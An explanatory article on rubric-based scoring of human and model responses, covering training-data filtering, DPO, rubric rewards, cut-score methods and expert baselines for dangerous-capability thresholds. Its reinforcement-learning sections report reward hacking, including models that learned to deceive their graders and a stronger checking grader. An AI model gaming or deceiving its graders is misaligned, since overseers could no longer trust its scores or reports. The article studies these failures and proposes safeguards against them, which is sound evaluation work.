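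Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should allow for limits of this kind. Researchers can give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or adapt the task to each. For example, image-recognition systems labelled certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd given that they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. Other differences remained even when the test was fair. The networks of the time could not learn to tell whether two shapes were the same, even though they chose between the same two answers as people did.

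Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers mostly question whether a language model's successes show real ability, but take its failures at face value. In one study they discuss, people beat models at handling deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

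It is not always clear which limits are irrelevant. Models once did well on analogies between strings of letters but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general grasp of analogy. Defenders answered that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which those models did badly without a programming tool. Because an excuse like this could explain away any failure, researchers need to test it by removing the extra demand and seeing whether the gap closes. Even if it does, whether the limit is irrelevant depends on what the score is used to claim. Messick notes that a heavy reading load distorts a measure of subject knowledge but is legitimate in a test for a job that requires reading. Similarly, miscounting may be irrelevant to a claim about a model's grasp of analogy but decisive for a claim about its bookkeeping.

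Human-centred criteria can also miss what models can do. Millière and Rathkopf object to dismissing a model's ability because the model reaches the answer in an unfamiliar way. A model can add if it uses a general method, even one no person uses, but not if it has only memorized a table of sums. Rubric writers make this mistake when they require the usual human steps. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a related bias, scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. A human baseline guards against this bias.

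Neither bias fully explains the failures that Mancoridis and colleagues found. A poem that doesn't rhyme when it should fails by any standard, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, failed about as often as the others. But reasoning did close the gap in some of the 2026 tests, so part of what looked like missing understanding in 2025 may have been a limit on performance.

### When the product is all that matters

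Many uses of a rubric don't require a conclusion about ability. Messick (1994), in *Alternative Modes of Assessment, Uniform Standards of Validity*, separates judging a piece of work for its own quality from using it as evidence of knowledge or skill. If a company needs a confidentiality clause, and a lawyer's version and a model's are equally good, it makes no difference to the company whether the model understands contract law.

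This defence also applies to future work of the same kind. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a score on a random sample of questions predicts the score on other questions from the same source, whether a person or a model answered them. A model that matched lawyers on 200 randomly chosen clauses should therefore roughly match them on the next 200 from the same mix, as long as the model and its instructions stay the same.

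A rubric covers only some of the qualities of a product and only some of the signs of an ability. Suppose one criterion asks whether a contract clause limits liability. A lawyer who includes the limit will usually also use terms that match the contract's definitions, so nobody wrote a criterion for the terms. If models more often include the limit but get the terms wrong, a model's clause will tend to be worse than a lawyer's clause with the same score. To check for this, experts can read a random sample of equal-scoring responses from people and models and count the serious faults that the rubric doesn't mention. If the counts are similar, a buyer can treat equal scores as a sign of equal quality.

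But buyers often want more than the document. The lawyer who drafted the clause may have to defend it in a negotiation, or notice six months later that a new product line has made it useless. A score for the clause is only indirect evidence of the abilities a client is relying on in those cases. To test them directly, an evaluator can have the lawyer and the model answer the other side's objections and revise the clause for the changed business, then score those responses as well.

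## How do shared rubric scores help choose and build training data?

Developers also use rubric scores to decide what a model learns from. They can filter responses by score, pair higher-scoring responses with lower-scoring ones, or use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Errors in the scores do more harm here than in a comparison, because training builds them into the model.

### Filtering a mixed pool

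Developers filter training data by scoring human and model responses to the same prompts on one rubric and discarding those below a cut-off. They then fine-tune a model to reproduce the rest. Suppose they collect 100 human and 100 model answers to patients' questions, the rubric gives most of its points for covering a list of topics, and the cut-off is 70 out of 100.

| Type of answer | Human | Human, kept | Model | Model, kept |
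|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full overview | 30 | 18 | 90 | 80 |
| Short, direct answer | 40 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Asks for missing information | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 100 | 82 |

The filter keeps 82 model answers and only 20 human ones. Overviews made up 60% of the pool before filtering and make up 96% after. A model trained on the remaining answers will get few short examples and none that ask the patient a question, which is sometimes the right response. Keeping mostly model answers also reduces variety of style. In a set of story passages that researchers at Meta studied, sentence length had a standard deviation of 12.6 words in the human originals and 6.4 in one model's versions.

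If the human answers were bad, the filter worked as intended. But if the grader marked them down for their style, or the rubric's author didn't anticipate answers that ask a question back, the developers have thrown away good data. Experts can find out which happened by rescoring a sample of the discarded answers. Keeping the best half of each group would preserve more variety, but would also keep some weaker answers if one group really is worse.

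### From scores to pairs

Pairs need two responses to the same prompt. The one with the higher score becomes the preferred response $y^+$ and the other the rejected response $y^-$. A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adjusts the model to reduce

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right).$$

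Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is that probability before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The expression gets smaller as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

The formula does not include the size of the score difference, so a pair scored 71 and 69 counts as much as one scored 95 and 40. If each score has a typical error of 5 points, the difference between two scores has a typical error of about 7. The higher-scored response is then actually better only about 61% of the time when the gap is 2 points, and about 98% of the time when it is 15. Requiring a minimum gap therefore removes most of the mislabelled pairs, but it does not correct for a grader that consistently scores human responses too low. With such a grader, the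 human response is usually the rejected one, and the model learns to write less like a person, regardless of the responses' actual faults.

### The score as a reward

In reinforcement learning the model produces its own training data. It writes several responses to a prompt, a grader scores each one on the rubric, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each reward $R_i$ with the others for the same prompt:

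$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{SD}(R)}$$

Suppose four responses score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the values of $A_i$ are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training makes the last response more likely and the other three less likely.

A grader that adds 0.1 to every response's score changes none of these values, so uniform leniency is harmless here, as it is in a comparison of averages. Leniency towards particular features is a problem because, over thousands of attempts, some responses will have those features by chance, and training reinforces them.

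### Criteria from expert answers

People don't need to write responses during this kind of training, but their work can still shape the rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts with reference answers, some by experts and some by stronger models. For each prompt, an OpenAI model turned the reference answer into 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. During training, GPT-4o-mini used these criteria to score responses from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

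In the best rubric method, the grader read the rubric and then gave each response one overall rating. This method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than having the grader rate each response from 1 to 10 with no rubric. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points. Adding up the criteria with fixed weights did somewhat worse than the best method, and using one generic list for every prompt did worse still.

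In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
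| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The last method beats plain ratings by 12 points, but just showing the grader the reference answer accounts for 7.8 of them. Imitating the experts' answers did worst, perhaps because those answers leave out much of what HealthBench's criteria require.

GPT-4o-mini graded responses both in training and in the main HealthBench test, so some of the 31% gain may come from responses that suit that grader. The plain-rating method used the same grader, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because that test has an answer key.

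### Criteria from what separates two responses

Ranked pairs of responses are plentiful, unlike good reference answers. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) derives criteria from such pairs, using a method called contrastive rubric generation. A model receives the prompt, the responses and their ranking, and generates criteria that explain the ranking. The criteria include hard rules, which are requirements stated in the prompt, and principles, such as sound reasoning or a consistent tone.

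The same model then judges the responses again using the new rubric. Liu and colleagues discard the rubric if the model gets more than half of the pairs for that prompt wrong. They use the remaining rubrics to train one small model to write rubrics for new prompts and another to apply them.

One example is a request for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two rival graders chose the longer, more colourful response, which broke the limit. The generated rubric listed the limit as a hard rule, and the grader that used it chose the shorter response. Across a set of tests, that grader picked the better response 70.1% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the best rival of similar size. Using it to train a model had a modest effect. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 21.6 to 23.8 on HealthBench after DPO, compared with 22.5 and 22.7 using two other graders.

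The consistency check is weaker than it looks. Many prompts have only one pair, and on those a useless rubric will pass at least half the time, or more often if the model could have guessed the ranking unaided. Passing also doesn't show that the criteria are the real reason for the ranking. For the science and medical prompts, other models had ranked the responses, so the criteria partly reflect those models' preferences. *CDRRM* (2026) refines the method by describing each response separately before contrasting them, but its rubrics must still agree with the original labels.

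### Meta's search for rubrics that favour experts

If model graders supply the rankings, they may place expert writing below a model's. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a report from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this with published computer-science papers. They removed one section, such as the introduction or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and grader.

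When asked only which version was better, the graders chose the model's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the grader. With a rubric generated for each paper, the model's version won every time. Those rubrics mostly listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so a section that summarized the whole paper scored well, while the original lost points for leaving out details its authors had deliberately put elsewhere.

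Li and colleagues assumed that the experts' sections were better and searched for rubrics that scored them higher. The search revised the instructions for writing a rubric. In each round, Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, followed the current instructions to write criteria for each paper, without access to the missing section. It then used the criteria to score the original section and a version it wrote itself. Another model, Kimi K2.6, received the size of the score gap and the worst cases, and rewrote the instructions. It was told to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".

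The search used 32 sections from eight papers, with 20 sections from five other papers held out. On the held-out sections, the human score minus the model score went from −4.2 to +2.76 on a 10-point scale. The final figure is probably slightly too high, because it is the best of seven rounds and comes from only five papers. The model's scores fell more than the experts' scores rose.

The winning instructions cap a criterion at 5 points out of 10 for even a single detail that belongs in another section, and they forbid a related-work section from mentioning the authors' own method. Many good papers break the second rule, since related work is a natural place to explain what is new. The instructions also explicitly require the rubric to separate excellent human writing from model writing, so the rubric suits training but not a neutral comparison.

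Whether a grader could detect the gap depended on the grader's strength and on the task. The table shows averages over several sets of optimized rubrics, with Muse Spark 1.1 as the writer. Positive numbers mean the expert scored higher.

| Grader | Papers | Stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | +1.3 | +4.6 | +2.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +1.6 | +2.3 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3.8 | +1.2 | +2.1 | +1.1 |
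| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

On papers, the weakest grader did as well as the strongest, probably because a rule such as "no exact results in the introduction" is easy to apply. On stories and Wikipedia articles, the weakest grader scored the model above the experts even with the optimized rubrics.

### Do those rubrics track quality?

A rubric that only detected model-written text would favour weak human papers as much as strong ones. Li and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5.6's writing with human papers of low, medium and high quality. The human papers led by 0.37, 0.95 and 1.39 points respectively, as expected if the rubric measures quality. But Muse Spark 1.1 had rated the papers' quality, and ratings by the same model also determined which papers went into the search, so the result may partly reflect Muse Spark's consistency with itself.

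They then trained Qwen3.5-27B with the rubrics as the reward and Qwen3.8 as the grader. For papers, they ran the search three times, each time against the latest version of the model, and trained on the rubrics from the first two searches. GPT-5.6 graded the final test on a scale where the expert original scores 10. The score for papers is the lowest from the three sets of rubrics.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
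|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

Human evidence is limited. In blind comparisons, the researchers themselves preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2 on paper sections and 19 times to 1 on stories. They were judging sections of their own papers and knew what the training rewarded. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) notes that these 38 judgments were the human evidence behind a Meta researcher's announcement that the team had "solved the AI slop problem", where "slop" means poor AI writing.

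Even if the 18 paper judgments were independent, winning 16 of them would be compatible with a true preference rate anywhere from about 65% to 99%. The result is still good evidence that training improved the model, but it doesn't show that the rubrics are right to rank experts above models, because nobody compared the model's sections with the originals.

### Learning to satisfy the grader

A model trained long enough on a rubric learns to satisfy the grader instead of the rubric's purpose. This over-optimization, or reward hacking, happened in the Meta experiment. Training on the first set of paper rubrics raised the model's score on them from 8.1 to 11.0, above the expert originals. The second set came from a search for the trained model's remaining faults. On that set, the trained model scored 7.0, below the untrained model's 10.4. Further training on the second set brought its score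 back up to 10.4.

The second set also ranked most other models above the experts, with GPT-5.6 at 11.5, so criteria that reveal one writer's faults can evidently miss those of another.

Some changes in the writing didn't show up in the rubric score. In the story task, training on the rubric alone doubled the average sentence length from 13.4 to 27.1 words, well above the human average of 17.1. When Li and colleagues added a small program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, punctuation and similar features, the average fell to 19.7 words, but the rubric score was 8.2 with or without the program.

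In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues tracked the problem under more controlled conditions in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard and trained smaller graders to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. They used the small graders to train three writing models, then scored the models' responses to 1,000 new prompts with both the training grader and gpt-oss-120b.

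Most of the writing models trained with graders that gave a score straight away eventually reached the training grader's maximum score of 9. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Larger graders delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Giving the largest grader a rubric for each prompt raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 0.88 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, but the models trained with it declined in the same way. High agreement on ordinary responses is evidently a poor predictor of agreement on the odd ones that training eventually produces.

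Liu and colleagues read responses from models trained with graders that reasoned before scoring, and found that the models had learned to deceive both those graders and gpt-oss-120b, a stronger grader. The models' high scores from gpt-oss-120b had made it seem that reasoning graders solved the problem. A stronger model grader is therefore a useful check, but it can't replace people.

The pattern also appears when the rubric supplies the whole reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and tested it on hard HealthBench questions. GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and slipped to about 28% by step 600. Harsher grading alone could explain why Claude's scores were lower, but not why they stopped rising.

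### Grader mistakes and gaps in the rubric

Two faults can cause this, and they need different remedies. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the faults by having three leading models check the training grader's decisions. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and counted how many of those decisions all three checkers rejected.

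With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, counted things it only implied, or accepted the right topic in place of the right claim. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related error: graders award points for empty assurances and generic safety advice. One way to catch this error is to delete the relevant content from a response and see whether the grader still awards the point.

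The other fault is in the rubric, where most criteria rewarded including something and few penalized false or needless additions. Even when the stronger grader was used in training, model graders that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while graders that judged without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A better grader cannot fix the rubric's gaps, because it only applies the same criteria more accurately.

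### Safeguards

A rubric used as a training reward cannot fairly measure the trained model, especially against people who never practised on it. The evaluation needs a separate rubric, ideally written by different authors and applied by a grader from another model family. The third set of rubrics in the Meta experiment partly meets this standard, because the model did not train on it but the same search method produced it. Training raised the model's score on that set from 8.4 to 9.6, much less than the rise from 8.1 to 11.3 on the first set.

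Human raters whose judgments aren't used in training can catch what both rubrics miss. They should compare the trained model's responses with those of experts and of an earlier version of the model, without knowing which is which. Eighteen judgments are enough to detect only a lopsided preference. If people prefer one version 60% of the time, it takes about 200 judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

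Raters also need to check responses during training, not just at the end. In a science version of the dropout experiment, quality peaked near step 200 and then fell by more than 21 points. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a measure that is easy to compute between human checks. The model writes responses given the rubric, and they then measure the probability that the same model assigns to those responses without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the checkers' score, so it could suggest when to stop training.

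Rubrics need revision as well. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing their defects before training. Yang and colleagues instead vary the rubric during training by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut works every time. Late in training, ignoring about half the criteria raised the stronger grader's score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Quality still fell after its peak, but by less.

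Developers should keep revising the rubric as models improve, because criteria that once separated good responses from bad ones may stop doing so. *Rubricon* (2026) notes that researchers seldom test generated rubrics on responses from stronger, later models. Each revision also changes the scale, so a 9 on the new rubric is not comparable with a 9 on the old one. Developers can keep responses from people and earlier versions of the model and rescore them whenever the rubric changes.

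## How are human scores used to set thresholds?

Training often requires knowing only which responses score higher. But before licensing a doctor or releasing a model, someone has to set a threshold on the scale, called a cut score, and justify it.

A threshold can be based on what the task requires. For example, a pharmacist has to catch dangerous drug interactions, no matter how many colleagues miss them. Testing experts call this kind of threshold absolute, or criterion-referenced. A relative, or norm-referenced, threshold depends on how people perform, as when an exam passes the top 70% of candidates. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* warns that relative thresholds can pass incompetent candidates and fail competent ones. Claims that a model has reached "human level" also use relative thresholds, so a model can meet one by matching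 people at a task that people do badly.

In practice, absolute cuts also depend on human ability, because judges' ideas of what people should do always depend partly on what they think people can do. Nobody would require a three-minute mile for proficiency in physical education, as Zieky and Perie point out in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide from the testing organization ETS. A pass mark that allows for ordinary human mistakes may therefore be too lenient for a model that could avoid them.

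### Pass marks in professional exams

The best-known way to set an absolute cut score is the Angoff method. UK tests for many foreign-trained doctors and the first stage of the US medical licensing exam use it. Judges imagine a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimate how likely that candidate is to get each question right. To calculate the cut score, Fisdap's *How to set a cut score* (2015) averages the judges' estimates for each question, then averages across questions. In this invented example, three judges apply the method to a rubric with four equally weighted criteria.

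| Criterion | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the likely diagnosis | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Orders the right test | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Warns of a drug interaction | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Plans the follow-up | 40% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Average | 65% | 55% | 60% | 60% |

The cut is 60%. If the warning earned three times as many points as each of the others, the cut would be (85 + 70 + 3 × 50 + 35) / 6, or about 57%. The judges' individual cuts range from 55% to 65%, and their average has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so another panel could easily choose a different cut. Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15 judges and a check against real candidates' scores.

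Judges find it hard to estimate how many borderline candidates would know the material. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls such estimates practically impossible, and *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* notes that judges may have very different borderline candidates in mind. In *Standard setting anchor statements*, Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021) instead asked judges how important it is to know the material. Asking about importance suits a shared rubric better, because a drug warning is equally important whether a person or a model writes the advice.

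Two other methods set the threshold from actual performances. In a clinical skills exam described in *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, assessors filled in a checklist and also judged each student's performance as a whole. In the borderline-group method, the passing score is the average checklist score of the students they judged borderline. In the contrasting-groups method, researchers plot the score distributions of the students judged to have passed and those judged to have failed, and set the passing score where the two curves cross.

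Suppose the passing students average 75 and the failing ones 55, both with a standard deviation of 10. If the groups are equally large, their score curves cross at 65. If four times as many students passed as failed, curves that show numbers of students cross at about 58. A cut there minimizes the total number of mistakes, but it passes 38% of the failing students, compared with 16% at a cut of 65.

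The contrasting-groups method can also test whether a score on a shared rubric means the same thing for people and models. Experts can sort human and model responses into acceptable and unacceptable without seeing the rubric scores. Researchers can then find one cut score for people and another for models, using equal-area curves so that different pass rates don't move the cuts. If the cut is 65 for people and 72 for models, a score of 68 probably means acceptable work from a person but not from a model.

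Different methods can produce very different pass marks for the same exam. In *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2018), six professors applied four methods to the same 250 questions. The Angoff method gave a pass mark of 71.27 out of 100, and the other three gave pass marks between 62 and 64.49. A model that scored 66 would therefore pass under those three methods and fail under Angoff. *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams* (Yim and Shin, 2020) reports Angoff pass marks of 74.4 and 76.8 for two mock nursing exams, compared with the traditional pass mark of 60%. A model can therefore pass a licensing exam under the official rule even if an expert panel would have set a higher pass mark.

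A single cut on the total also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Zieky and Perie give the example of a student who scores 36 in algebra, where the cut is 30, and 20 in geometry, where it is 26. The total of 56 equals the two cuts combined, so the student passes on the total but would fail if both subjects had to be passed. Models can combine strengths and weaknesses in unfamiliar ways, which is a good reason to set a separate minimum for criteria such as safety.

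### Which people count as "human level"?

Suppose the average expert scores 62 on a rubric, the best expert 80, and a pooled panel of experts 88. A model that scores 75 is 13 points above the average expert, 5 below the best and 13 below the panel. Its developer could correctly say that it "exceeds experts" by using the average as the threshold, and a critic could correctly say that it "falls short of experts" by using the best expert or the panel.

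The panel's pooled score can exceed every member's score because the panel gets credit for a criterion if any member meets it. If three experts each had an independent 62% chance of meeting each criterion, the panel would meet about 95% of them. Real experts tend to miss some of the same criteria, so the gain is usually smaller. The pooled score is a sensible threshold if the model would replace a team that works together, but not if it would replace one person.

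The best individual's score depends on how many people took part. If experts' scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10, the best of five will be about 12 points above the average and the best of 57 about 23 points above it. Recruiting more people therefore raises a threshold based on the top score, even if they are no better than the first five. The top score also includes some luck, so the same person would probably score lower on a second attempt. A percentile, such as the score that a quarter of experts exceed, depends much less on the number of participants.

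As with the law professors' answers, which human score to use depends on who would do the work without the model. A clinic that would otherwise rely on whichever doctor is on duty needs to compare the model's score with the average score of its own doctors.

### Parity and non-inferiority

In pairwise comparisons, parity means that the model wins as often as it loses. Counting each tie as half a win, the model's win rate is

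$$\frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}},$$

and parity is 50% however many ties there are. With 84 wins, 24 ties and 92 losses, the rate is (84 + 12) / 200 = 48%. Counting ties as full wins, as OpenAI's headline GDPval figures do, would raise it to 54% and make the side that lost more often look like the winner.

A rate of 48% doesn't establish parity. If the 200 comparisons are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41.5% to 54.5%, which includes both a clear disadvantage and a small lead. The lack of a significant difference may only mean that the study was small.

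Researchers use a non-inferiority test to check whether the model is at most slightly worse. They choose a margin, the largest disadvantage that users would accept in return for lower cost or faster work. With a margin of 5 points, the whole interval has to lie above 45%. The model in this example fails, and at the same win rate it would need about 940 comparisons to pass. Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can make almost any model pass.

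The same reasoning applies to rubric scores. In the cardiology study by Cicek and colleagues, the confidence interval for GPT-4o's lead over the physicians had a lower bound of zero. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was better, but good evidence that it was not much worse on those cases.

### Scores near the line

The standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical error in a single score, matters most near a cut score. With a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.84, the SEM is 10 × √(1 − 0.84) = 4 points. A score of 73 does not clearly pass a cut of 70, because a candidate whose true score is exactly 70 would score 73 or more about 23% of the time. The doubt is greater if the candidate comes from a group that averages 60. High scores in such a group are partly luck, so the best estimate of the candidate's true score is 60 + 0.84 × 13, or 70.9. There is then about a 40% chance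 that the true score is below 70.

An SEM calculated from people's scores does not apply to a model, which may vary much more or less from one attempt to the next. Researchers can run the model several times and average the results, but this does not remove the error that comes from which tasks happened to be on the test. The pass mark is also uncertain. If it comes from a panel like the one in the Angoff example, the error in the difference between the score and the pass mark is √(4² + 2.9²), or about 4.9 points.

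Since some mistakes are unavoidable, the cut should depend on which kind costs more. Zieky and Perie use the example of airline pilots, for whom a wrong pass is clearly more harmful than a wrong fail. If a wrong pass costs $c_P$ and a wrong fail costs $c_F$, passing someone makes sense only when the probability that they deserve to pass is at least

$$\frac{c_P}{c_P + c_F}.$$

If a wrong pass is nine times as bad as a wrong fail, a candidate should pass only when the probability that their true score meets the standard is at least 90%. With a standard error of measurement of 4 and no other information about the candidate, this raises the cut score from 70 to about 75. If a wrong fail is three times as bad as a wrong pass, a 25% probability is enough and the cut score falls to about 67. Statistics can turn these ratios into a cut score, but people have to judge how bad each mistake is.

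A high score for a dangerous capability is a warning sign, and missing it is usually worse than raising a false alarm. The threshold that triggers safeguards should therefore be below the level at which experts think the danger begins.

### Expert baselines for dangerous capabilities

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how a developer uses expert scores in such decisions. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce, world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons. Two of the automated tests compare the model with people.

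| Test | People | Score that counts as notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images (CB-1) | Experts, average 0.221 | Expert average | 0.58 |
| Designing biological sequences and predicting their properties (CB-2) | 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology | 75th percentile, then the best person | Above the 75th percentile on design and the 90th on prediction |

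Neither result alone triggers a threshold. The first supports Anthropic's view that the model may have CB-1 capabilities, and the company treats it as if it does. Its safeguards include real-time filters, restricted access to unfiltered versions, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 matches the top performers in the US job market on the second test, but it considers success on that test necessary but not sufficient for CB-2. It decided that the model had not reached CB-2, but still applied broader safeguards than it had used for weaker models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports the same decision for that model.

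Some thresholds don't come from human scores. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The 0.81 is so close to the threshold that measurement error could easily have put it below.

The CB-2 decision depended more on the judgments of experts who had worked with the model. They rated its help from 0 to 4, where 3 means comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to a world-leading expert. The biology experts' median rating was 2, and no expert has given any model a 4. Two chemistry experts considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Because the raters were so few and disagreed so much, the choice of experts could affect the result considerably. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* also notes how much the assessment depends on this kind of labour-intensive human testing.

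In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but objected that readers cannot tell what higher number would have changed the decision. No report in the expert exercise for that model scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but it is unclear whether a 5 or an 8 would have been enough. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends defining thresholds when designing an evaluation rather than debating them while it is under way. Without a number set in advance, evaluators can keep finding reasons why the latest result falls short.

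Human baselines also stop being useful once models pass them. Recent Claude models beat the highest human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic now asks whether a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. One sign it looks for is AI doubling the pace of progress for a sustained period. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

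It is harder to say whether the pace has doubled. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI has accelerated research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3, and disagrees with the company's decision that the threshold does not apply. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether the company has reached a threshold of 2. If missing the danger is the worse mistake, that uncertainty is a reason to act as though it has.

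### Is matching experts the right bar?

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that a score below expert level is a natural threshold for ruling out risk. To meet it, a developer has to show that the model is clearly worse than experts, which is the reverse of a non-inferiority test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. When the reviewers added expert scores, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, so none of the six could rule out risk by this standard. A small expert sample makes ruling out risk even harder because the expert average is also uncertain.

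A model that scores clearly below expert level may still be a concern, because it can help someone who has no expert to ask. In an exercise with Mythos 5.1, PhD-level biologists and specialists in using language models worked in teams to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical pathogen. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored only marginally higher than the three teams without them, and graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. Expert level is therefore sometimes too high a threshold for concern. A better measure is uplift, the difference between what similar people achieve with and without the model.

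Expert level can also be too low a threshold. Virology experts averaged 0.221 on the image questions and presumably do their jobs well, so beating that average does not show that a model could do those jobs. Experts who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 (tried to draw out dangerous help) found it useful, but they also found overconfident plans and errors of scale. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. A novice may therefore gain less from the model than its test scores suggest.

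An expert baseline is most informative when the test covers the step that usually stops people, and when the experts are the kind whose help an attacker would otherwise need. A low model score on that step is reassuring if the evaluators tried hard to get the model's best work. A high score is a reason to test the rest of the process, and to add safeguards in the meantime if a mistake would be catastrophic.

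### When is an automated scorer good enough?

Testing organizations also set thresholds for the scorer. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) proposed a framework for high-stakes tests that covers agreement with human raters, links to other measures of the same ability, performance on new tasks and consequences for subgroups of test-takers. Three of its rules of thumb became common practice, according to Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*:

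- Quadratic weighted kappa, or the correlation, between automated and human scores is at least 0.70.
- Agreement with a human is less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans.
- The average automated and human scores differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The second rule is easy to meet when people agree poorly. If two humans have a kappa of 0.50, a scorer with a kappa of 0.45 passes the second rule and fails only the first.

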